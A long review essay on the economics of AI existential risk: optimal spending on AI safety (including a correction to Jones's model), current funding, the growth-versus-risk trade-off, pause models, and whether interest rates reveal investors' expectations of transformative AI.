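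Jones first tries values he considers low. He sets η at 0.01, so 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He sets V at 180, which is roughly a $10 million value of life divided by $56,000 of yearly consumption. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

For his main results, he specifies how the risk responds to spending. The baseline is a one-off risk of 1% that materializes after ten years. Half of it can't be removed at any price, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If X is total spending in years of GDP, then

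risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^X

Spending a year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones uses a risk aversion coefficient of 2 and discounts the future by 1% a year. He also reduces V to about 120, because today's 40-year-olds will have fewer years left to live when the danger arrives.

The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk comes out at 15.8% a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%. If the danger is 20 years away, the share is 10.2% a year, because the spending can be spread over more years.

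Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Allowing risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7%.

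These estimates place no value on people who aren't born yet. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population, the baseline share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%, and the average across simulations rises to 18.4%.

### Counting the cost of all ten years

These shares are too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost the average American about $88,000 in consumption and, according to Jones's formula, lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $33,000. Removing the entire 1% would be worth only $100,000.

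The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures income and safety spending per ten-year period but the value of life in single years of consumption, so the calculation includes ten years of benefits from the spending and only one year of its cost. In ten-year units, V should be about 12 instead of 120. Using 120 reproduces the shares in the March 2025 version, including those for other period lengths, and Jones's slides from August 2025 contain the same condition.

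With the units corrected, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline raises the chance of survival by an amount worth only 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. The table shows the results for other cases.

| Assumption changed | Published share of GDP per year | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
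| Initial risk of 5% | Not reported | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 10% | Not reported | 15.8% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |

In the baseline, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, spending nothing would be best in about 85% of the simulations, and the average optimal share would fall well below 1% of GDP.

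The same correction applies to the simple sum. The 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, so spread over a decade it is 0.18% of consumption each year, or about $34 billion for the United States.

The correction undermines the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, which Jones repeats in the abstract of the published chapter. In a January interview with Gilson (2026), he put that 1% at more than $310 billion a year and said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The latter claim is weaker and could still be true. The corrected baseline and the simple sum both start from a 1% risk, but the first gives zero and the second $34 billion a year, mainly because they make different assumptions about the effect of spending.

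### Covid and asteroids

Jones also draws a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. At the same ratio, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year over ten years.

The comparison is weak because 0.3% is roughly the share of Americans who died despite the precautions. To judge whether the 4% was well spent, we would need to know how many deaths it prevented. Jones accepts that there is little reason to call 4% the best amount. In 2020 he and two colleagues estimated that people would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, based on a mortality rate of 0.44%.

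In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves. A government that paid for vaccines could also give them to its own citizens first. But spending that prevents extinction protects everyone in the world, whoever pays for it.

She suggests asteroid defence as a closer parallel. She estimates that the United States has spent at most about $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids. She guesses that this halved the risk, which would lower an American's chance of being killed over ten years by about 1 in 80,000. That works out to about $750,000 per American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

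The $750,000 is a price, though Chevalier treats it as the value that the government implicitly placed on a life. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 may value her life at far more than the purchase implies. The low figure shows underspending only if NASA could have bought more protection at a similar price and Congress refused to pay. There is some evidence that Congress was reluctant. In 2005 it ordered NASA to track large asteroids but at first provided little money for the work. By contrast, 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority.

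Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, compares AI with climate change instead. He puts the share the United States spends on climate mitigation and prevention at about 0.6–1.2%. But while governments know fairly well how wind farms affect emissions, he asks what an investment in AI safety would consist of.

### Why willingness to pay is a ceiling

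Growiec and Prettner's estimates are even larger than Jones's. With log utility, the planner in their model would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

The figure is easy to reproduce. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, discounted welfare in a safe boom, multiplied by the discount rate, is ln C₀ + g/ρ = 10.76 + 10 = 20.76. A 10% chance of extinction reduces this by a tenth, or 2.076. Giving up a fraction w of consumption lowers log utility by −ln(1 − w) every year. The planner is indifferent when this loss equals 2.076, which gives w = 87.5%.

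The model's high starting consumption has little effect on this result. If a life-year is worth six years of consumption, ln C₀ is 6 and the loss is 1.6 instead of 2.076. The planner would still give up 80% of consumption.

Most of the sacrifice would come from income generated by the boom, which people today don't have. Someone who gives up 87.5% of her consumption keeps an eighth of it, but at 30% growth she is back at today's level within seven years and keeps getting richer. If consumption grew by only 1.75% a year, the same planner would give up 68%, or 48% if a life-year is worth six years of consumption. The payments also start when AI takes over. By then, in Growiec and Prettner's account, it's too late to solve alignment, so this money couldn't pay for the research needed beforehand.

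These percentages are only a ceiling, since the right amount to spend depends on how much safety the money buys. Willingness to pay alone isn't enough to establish Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that underinvestment in safety is "colossal", because their model contains no link between spending and risk.

They also claim that even Yann LeCun's very low p(doom) would justify spending at least 10% of consumption a year. They put the chance of bad goals at 1% and the chance of a later failure to correct them at another 1%, for a total risk of about 2%. But that figure assumes AI has already taken over, while LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% does not.

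To match his figure elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and Prettner assume a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 1% chance of takeover if it does. Together, these probabilities divide the risk by 200, but the willingness-to-pay calculation leaves them out. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would pay 25% of consumption when they are left out and 0.14% when they are included.

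If a life-year is worth six years of consumption, the 0.14% falls to about 0.11%, or roughly $20 billion a year for the United States. That is still a lot to spend on a risk that LeCun considers negligible, but the figure applies only if the spending eliminates the risk entirely, and his actual estimate could be far below 0.01%.

### The ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they give future generations no weight. They object to the common argument that extinction would prevent vast numbers of future lives. A government that accepted it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that. Standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use, avoids this problem because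 it counts only what people alive now would pay for their own safety.

Shulman and Thornley start with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They assume that it would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people. An American's risk of dying this way in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

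On the same assumptions, AI alone accounts for about 0.6%. The risk of death may be lower, because people could survive some of the catastrophes that Ord counts. Shulman and Thornley also spread the risk evenly over the century, though they accept that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away.

There are about 340 million Americans, so under their approach, at $10 million per life, $1 billion is well spent if it lowers everyone's risk of death by more than 1 in 3.4 million. In his slides, Jones calls it "straightforward" to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. If the government spent that much every year for ten years, it would have to remove about 3% of a 1% risk to justify the cost.

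In Jones's baseline formula, spending a trillion dollars on safety removes only about 1.1% of the risk, which is why the corrected optimum is zero. The best amount to spend can therefore be a trillion dollars or nothing, depending on whether a trillion dollars would remove 3% of the risk or 1%, and nobody can measure the effect that precisely.

To address concern for later generations, Shulman and Thornley propose that governments also pay for things that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges from which civilization could recover, to the extent that voters today want them.

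### What is spent now

Growiec and Prettner rely on old figures: about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 and about 400 people working on alignment in 2022. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's similar estimate of $10–50 million for 2020.

Spending has grown a lot since then. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the grant-maker Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and the total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plan to give $100 million and $20–40 million respectively in 2026. If Longview keeps up its pace and all this money goes to AI safety, the three funders will provide nearly half a billion dollars that year.

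Single organizations now raise sums that would once have funded most of the field. The research group FAR.AI reported over $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). AI developers and several philanthropists set up a much smaller joint fund in late 2023, with a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

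*A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. These figures can't simply be added together, because they cover different years and may include some of the same money. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could be a large part of the total.

Even if the true total were $3 billion a year, it would be about 0.01% of American GDP. Lashkari puts investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, a hundred times as much. Jones's corrected calculation gives $34 billion a year, more than ten times the $3 billion.

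### What would another billion dollars achieve?

Jones bases the case for spending on the value of life, for which economists have decades of evidence, and on the size of the risk, for which there are at least surveys. He has no data on how much spending would reduce the risk, so he assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99% of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely.

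The shape of his formula matters as much as that range. In the baseline, the first billion dollars is only about 1.4 times as effective as the average billion in a programme that costs a whole year's GDP. Real programmes usually start with the cheapest and most promising work, so the first billion should do far more than the ten-thousandth. The simple sum instead assumes a constant elasticity of 0.01, so every doubling of spending removes 0.7% of the remaining risk, whether from $1 billion to $2 billion or from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. At a risk of 1%, the first of these doublings would be worth over $200 billion to Americans, which seems implausibly high for an extra $1 billion.

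The amount that researchers could use well is also limited. At $1 million each for pay and computing, $34 billion a year would employ 34,000 people, and in 2022 the field had about 400. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, discusses a possible surge in donations and asks how much of it the field could use well. A government that tried to spend 1% of GDP next year would probably fund a lot of weak research. If it spread the same money over a decade, it could train people first.

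Some safety spending could increase the risk. Methods that make an AI follow instructions more reliably also make it easier to sell, which brings in money for building more powerful systems. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how AI develops, so safety spending and the pace of AI are hard to choose separately. If the most effective measure is to slow AI development, its main cost is lost economic growth, which wouldn't appear in any safety budget.

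Spending can be worthwhile even when its effect is uncertain. To this planner, a one-in-ten chance of removing 30% of the risk is worth as much as removing 3% for certain. The first additional billion dollars has to remove only about 1/34,000 of a 1% risk to pay for itself, which seems likely if the research is any good. The weakness of this argument is that the backers of almost any project could claim such a tiny effect, and nobody could prove them wrong. The case for spending a few billion dollars more, partly to find out which methods work, is much stronger than the case for spending hundreds of billions a year.

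### Who would pay?

Even a well-founded budget would need a source of funding. Jones compares the AI laboratories to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab thinks the others will race anyway and that it might be safer than they are, so it races too. He suggests funding safety research with a tax on AI chips, which would also make racing more expensive.

Countries face a similar problem. Chevalier calculates that Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and most other countries spend almost nothing. She warns that with AI, countries could not only leave the spending to others but also add to the risk. If the United States restricted its own developers, a country with more to gain from fast growth could take more risks, which would undo part of the protection Americans gained from the restrictions.

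## Does faster growth raise or lower the total risk?

Besides paying for safety, a society can change how fast it develops technology. If the world is already dangerous, slowing down can mean more years in danger, even though it looks cautious. At a hazard of 1% a year, getting through a dangerous period in 50 years instead of 100 raises humanity's chance of survival from 37% to 61%.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress shortens the time people spend at each level, so it can lower the total risk even if it raises the hazard for a while. If progress stops, the hazard stays constant, and any constant hazard above zero eventually kills everyone. The paper's example is a world returned to 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through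 the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

Faster growth lowers the total risk only if more advanced technology eventually brings the hazard close to zero. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that.

Safety also has to improve with technology, not just with time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is proportional to technology divided by the square of time, so safety improves at the same rate however fast technology grows. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total risk is only 2%. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that humanity has an 83% chance of surviving the first century and a 14% chance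 of surviving 10,000 years. Treaties and trust between governments may take years to build however fast laboratories work. If so, faster AI progress would leave people less protected at each level of technology.

### How wealth can buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the hazard:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of that maximum and give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or banning risky products. The exponent α determines how much technology raises the hazard, β determines how much giving up consumption lowers it, and δ̄ is a constant.

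With α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard doubles if technology doubles and people consume all of the gain. If they keep their old consumption and use the whole gain for safety, x and the hazard both halve. The hazard falls in this case because β is larger than α. If it weren't, only a fall in consumption towards zero could prevent a catastrophe. In the original 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner similarly warned that a catastrophe might be unavoidable if the danger grows strongly with the economy and research has rapidly diminishing returns.

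Whether the planner wants to buy enough safety depends on risk aversion, θ. Once she starts giving up consumption, the best hazard is

δ = C^(1−θ) / (β × V)

Here C is consumption and V is the value of humanity's future. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth so much that the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, if θ is above 1, V approaches a ceiling while extra consumption keeps losing value, so the planner wants an ever lower hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern proposed for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) traces the shift towards safety to a 2016 model by Jones, in which inventors choose between ordinary and life-saving technology.

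The table shows what their formulas imply if α = 1, β = 2 and technology grows by 2% a year.

| Risk aversion θ | Hazard in the long run | Can humanity survive indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles at a constant level | No |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/time | No |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% a year | Yes |
| 2 | Falls by 0.7% a year | Yes |

A hazard that falls in proportion to 1/time still falls too slowly, because the total hazard over time grows without limit. So a θ above 1, which makes Jones's planner wary of risking extinction for AI, also allows growth to make humanity safe in this model.

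Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example sets θ to 1.5 and starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because most of the risk comes in the centuries after the peak, as the hazard slowly declines. Permanently doubling the growth rate would halve the total risk and raise the chance of survival to 81%, even if people were no more careful at any given level of technology.

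In this example, though, the formula implies that a century after the peak people must be giving up at least 70% of what they could consume for the sake of safety. Current spending on AI safety is a tiny fraction of 1% of GDP. The comparison isn't exact, because the 70% covers every technology and includes income lost through regulation. Still, few countries have given up that much even in wartime, and this sacrifice would have to last for centuries. Consumption would still grow throughout, by about 0.8% a year in the long run.

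### When the danger comes from the advance itself

Some dangers come from making an advance rather than from living with it. If a new kind of AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone when someone first switches it on, the risk is the same whether that happens this year or in ten years, unless people use the ten years to make it safer. Total risk then depends on how many such advances people make. Making the same advances more slowly doesn't reduce this risk by itself, though never making them would avoid it.

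Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard vary with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. The table compares crossing the dangerous period in 50 years with crossing it in 100. The chance of surviving the 100-year crossing is 37% in every case.

| ζ | Effect of doubling the speed on the yearly hazard | Chance of surviving the faster crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk per year) | None | 61% |
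| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | 49% |
| 1 (risk per advance) | Doubles | 37% |
| 2 | Quadruples | 14% |

For AI, ζ could be above 1 if each new model arrived before researchers had found the faults in the last one. The planner's response can offset this. For the usual values of θ, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration still lowers the total risk once people are making sacrifices for safety. But their formula assumes that the same safety effort protects against any number of simultaneous experiments. They point out that this assumption is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs.

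In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter.

The safest pace can be positive and still far below today's. Suppose the total hazard at today's pace is 1% a year for 100 years, and the part due to new advances rises with the square of the pace. If existing technology contributes 0.9 percentage points and new advances 0.1, the safest pace is three times today's. If the proportions are reversed, it is a third of today's. In both cases, the chance of survival is 55% at the safest pace, compared with 37% at today's. The case for acceleration therefore depends on how dangerous the world would be without further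 advances, and the people who most fear AI usually think new advances account for the larger part of the hazard.

### What waiting can teach

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman show why it can be best to adopt a promising technology slowly. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful, and some of the sectors using it will then be unable to switch back.

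Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If they start with a 50% probability that the technology is harmful, and a harmful technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year, that probability falls to 27% after ten years without one and to 5% after thirty. The planner therefore lets the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the others follow as confidence grows.

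It can be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, because its power to do harm also grows faster. At a discount rate of 5%, a yearly loss that starts at $1 has a present value of $33 if it grows by 2% a year and $100 if it grows by 4%. In either case, waiting another year gives up only that year's extra output. Faster improvement can speed up adoption at first by widening the new technology's lead over the old one, but beyond some date it always slows adoption.

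This result depends on the assumption that people learn at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI. In that case, people find problems sooner if they adopt AI faster, and the case for faster adoption is stronger if they can reverse the adoption.

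Both arguments apply better to disinformation or job losses than to extinction. Nobody could switch back after an extinction, and if AI in one sector could kill everyone, keeping it out of other sectors wouldn't limit the damage.

### What waiting can make safer

Delay can also give researchers time to reduce the danger. Houlden adds this possibility to Jones's model of how long to run a dangerous AI. The AI raises growth to 30% a year and carries a hazard of 1% a year, and waiting six months before using it lowers that hazard by 5% or 10%. In most of the cases he tries, the pause reduces welfare because it delays the boom. It helps only when θ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the hazard by 10%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, while losses are around 0.4%.

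Houlden also looked for the best length of pause and at first found that pausing was rarely worthwhile. He corrected this in August 2025 because his code had found local optima. It could settle on no pause because a short pause was worse, even if a pause of several years would have been better. The new code finds worthwhile pauses that the old code missed. He left the original table in place, but it isn't reliable evidence against pausing.

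*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a pause inside an AI laboratory. Running an existing model creates a risk every month, and training a stronger one creates a risk with each gain in ability. Slower development alone therefore increases the total risk, because it adds months of running the existing model without reducing the risk from training. A delay lowers the total risk only if safety research reduces it by more than the extra months add.

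Gan takes the numbers from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. At full speed, laboratories need 18 months to get from fully automated programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly all thinking tasks, and the chance of irreversibly losing control during that time is 75%. To keep the hazard below roughly 1% a month, safety research must cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, or almost six halvings. If the laboratory spent all its computing power on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months.

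The laboratory could do this research first and develop its models afterwards. Its computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts a year late, it can keep its original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use most of the others for safety. Gan calculates that such a strategy, with up to a year's delay, would leave an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers would lose all the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years.

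This works if safety research is at least about 70% as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply. Below 57%, no strategy can meet both the limit on risk and the limit on delay. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so the real figure could be above, below or between those thresholds.

### The cost of waiting

A delay postpones both the growth and the medical advances that AI might bring. The loss from postponing growth is fairly easy to estimate with the corrected version of Growiec and Prettner's model, whose planner values a life-year at six years of consumption. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, starting the boom a year later reduces her welfare by about 1.7% if θ is 1, 0.6% if it is 1.5 and 0.4% if it is 2. She would therefore accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk of immediate extinction by about that many percentage points.

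The loss of life from delay could be much larger. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He assumes that the risk of a fatal launch falls as safety research advances, and finds that the best delay for people alive today is usually less than ten years.

The middle column of the table uses his life expectancies of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, and assumes that a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. The last column instead maximizes humanity's chance of survival, assuming that other dangers pose a risk of 0.1% a year until a successful launch removes them.

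| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Best delay for people alive today | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 117 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3 years |

In the middle column, waiting is pointless if safety improves very slowly and doesn't need to be long if it improves very quickly, as Bostrom also found. The larger difference is between the two columns. If safety improves by 10% a year, people who want to live as long as possible should launch when the risk is still 19%, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait until it is below 1%.

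The middle column also overstates the number of deaths during short delays because it assumes a constant death rate. At a constant rate, an average of 40 remaining years means that 2.5% of people die each year. The real figure is about 0.75%, because many people are young. With realistic death rates, the best delay would be roughly fifteen years instead of nine. Discounting future years at 3% also lengthens the best delay, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than it is now.

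Bostrom suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Gan's model supports a late pause to the extent that safety research is more productive on advanced systems, but such a pause does nothing about the risks taken before it.

In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's argument for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom said in a discussion of the paper that he wouldn't endorse, all things considered, a standpoint that counts only people alive today.

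### Rivals

All these delays depend on someone being able to choose the pace for everyone. Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in the hazard that Trammell and Aschenbrenner predict.

A simple extension of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose ten equal countries each create a tenth of the hazard and care only about their own people, so each ignores nine tenths of the harm it might do. By a rough calculation, the hazard peaks about 80 years later and five times higher than in the original example, and the chance of surviving indefinitely falls from 65% to about 10%. Faster growth would still lower the total risk in this version, because each country eventually gets rich enough to want more safety for its own people.

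Rivalry may also make countries want dangerous technology because it is dangerous. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's early paper, argues that fear of conquest can drive countries to build such technology however rich they are. If so, wealth wouldn't reduce the hazard, and agreements between countries would matter more than the rate of growth.

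In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms similarly adopt the new technology too fast because they don't bear all the damage it might do. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If the government can't set such taxes, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough.

For AI, a rival also limits how long the leader can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore allows the leader at most a year's delay. After that, the rival would have the most advanced AI and might take less care. A delay of nine or 38 years would need the rival's agreement. According to Semafor, the AI Futures Project now proposes that the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier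 AI research.

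## Do interest rates show that investors expect either outcome?

Investors who expected AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, would have less reason to save. An extra dollar in twenty years is worth little to someone who expects to be ten times richer by then, and nothing to someone who expects to be dead. If enough people saved less for these reasons, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. Interest rates might therefore be better evidence of what investors believe than surveys, whose respondents have no money at stake in their answers.

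The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is interest after inflation. In the standard model it is

r = ρ + m + θg

where ρ is the discount rate, m the yearly hazard of extinction, θ the risk aversion coefficient and g the growth rate of consumption per person. Suppose θ is 1 and a lender expects to consume 10% more next year. An extra dollar will then be worth about 10% less to her than a dollar today, so she wants about 10% more back. If there is also a 1% chance that nobody will be alive to spend the repayment, she wants another 1%.

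A rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% therefore adds 8 percentage points to the real rate at θ = 1, and 16 points at θ = 2. A hazard of 1% a year adds only 1 point, the same as one extra point of growth at θ = 1. We can't tell from the interest rate alone which of the two has changed.

### Do rates follow growth?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) apply this rule to AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, an early draft of *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. With log utility and a discount rate of 1%, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), an essay named after the hypothesis that market prices reflect all available information, they noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were radically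 underestimating how soon it would come.

Their argument depends on interest rates rising with growth, but earlier research had found a weak or even negative link. Chow and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates of expected inflation. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with inflation, and professional forecasts from up to 89 countries. When forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher over the next ten years, the real rate on these bonds was about 0.6 points higher. It was only 0.2 points higher when they calculated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds.

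In comparisons of changes over time, each extra point of forecast growth added an average of about 0.5 points to interest rates. Eight extra points would therefore add about 4, though no country in the data came near such a boom. Changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to precede faster growth over the following decade or more. This evidence is limited because the American series starts in 1999. By 2022 it covered only four complete twenty-year periods, which overlapped almost entirely.

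Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals for evidence of how mortality affects saving. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and invested more in schooling. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But the people in these studies expected the world to continue after their deaths. Studies of the fear of nuclear war during the Cold War concern a risk closer to extinction, but according to the draft, some link that fear to more saving and others to less.

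### How much does a low rate rule out?

A safe bond pays the same amount in every future in which people survive, so its price depends on what a dollar would be worth to them on average across possible futures. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that AI will raise growth from 2% to 10% starting ten years from now. Thirty years from now, people in that future would be five times as rich as otherwise, so at θ = 1 a dollar would be worth a fifth as much to them. The average value of a dollar falls by only 8%, because nothing changes in the other 90% of futures. Spread over thirty years, that adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the interest rate.

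The table shows how many points each belief would add to the thirty-year real rate.

| Probability | Boom starting in ten years | Extinction within thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 7.7 |

A low rate is therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of either outcome, but it is little evidence of whether they give one a 10% chance, since even a 10% chance of infinite wealth would add only 0.4 percentage points to the rate. It is easier to rule out that investors think either outcome is likely soon. At the end of 2022, the ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. Investors who saw a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would have demanded about 7 percentage points for that risk alone.

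### Who would bet on extinction?

These calculations assume that people act on their beliefs, which is difficult for someone who expects extinction. She could borrow for thirty years and spend the money now, but few lenders would give her much without collateral. If she puts the risk at 20%, she must also plan for the 80% chance that she will have to repay.

A professional investor could instead bet that long-term bonds will fall in price. If real rates rose by one percentage point, a bond paying a single sum in thirty years would lose about 26% of its value. But the bet benefits her only if other investors become worried early enough for her to spend the winnings.

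Even a wealthy group of investors who expect transformative AI might not move the bond market, because pension funds, insurers and central banks hold government bonds for reasons that have little to do with AI. Chow and colleagues cite a model in which far-sighted investors price in a coming change that ordinary consumers ignore, but only if those investors have enough money to outweigh everyone else.

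People who expect a boom can buy shares in AI companies instead. But share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them. Extinction would make shares and bonds worthless.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how interest rates change when investors get news about AI, rather than how high rates are. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. If a release made investors expect abundance or extinction, yields on American government bonds (the return buyers get at the current price) should have risen.

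Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi had reported declines of similar size for releases in 2023 and 2024.

The statistical evidence is moderately strong. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure is 13%, which isn't significant by the usual standards.

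Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. The changes around the other 13 were small and insignificant.

Interest rates fall when investors expect less growth and also when they think doom is less likely, so the direction of the change doesn't show which expectation changed. In a simple model with θ = 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. Either change would explain the same fall in interest rates, since 2 × 0.049 = 0.098.

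Neither explanation is easy to believe. The fall in the yearly probability, multiplied by 30 releases, comes to 2.93 points. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start with a probability of at least 2.93% a year when ChatGPT came out, or nearly 60% over thirty years. The growth explanation would mean that investors lowered their growth expectations by almost 1.5 points a year, mostly in response to news that AI was progressing faster than expected.

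Andrews and Farboodi tested whether fear of extinction alone could explain the changes in bond prices. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one that fall due on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio did change for bonds with nine or more years to run, so something else must have changed, perhaps expected inflation. The test doesn't rule out a change in fear of extinction as well.

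In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied how the natural rate changed in three-day windows around 26 releases, mostly the same ones. The natural rate is the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Their four estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those windows, or about 0.01 points per release.

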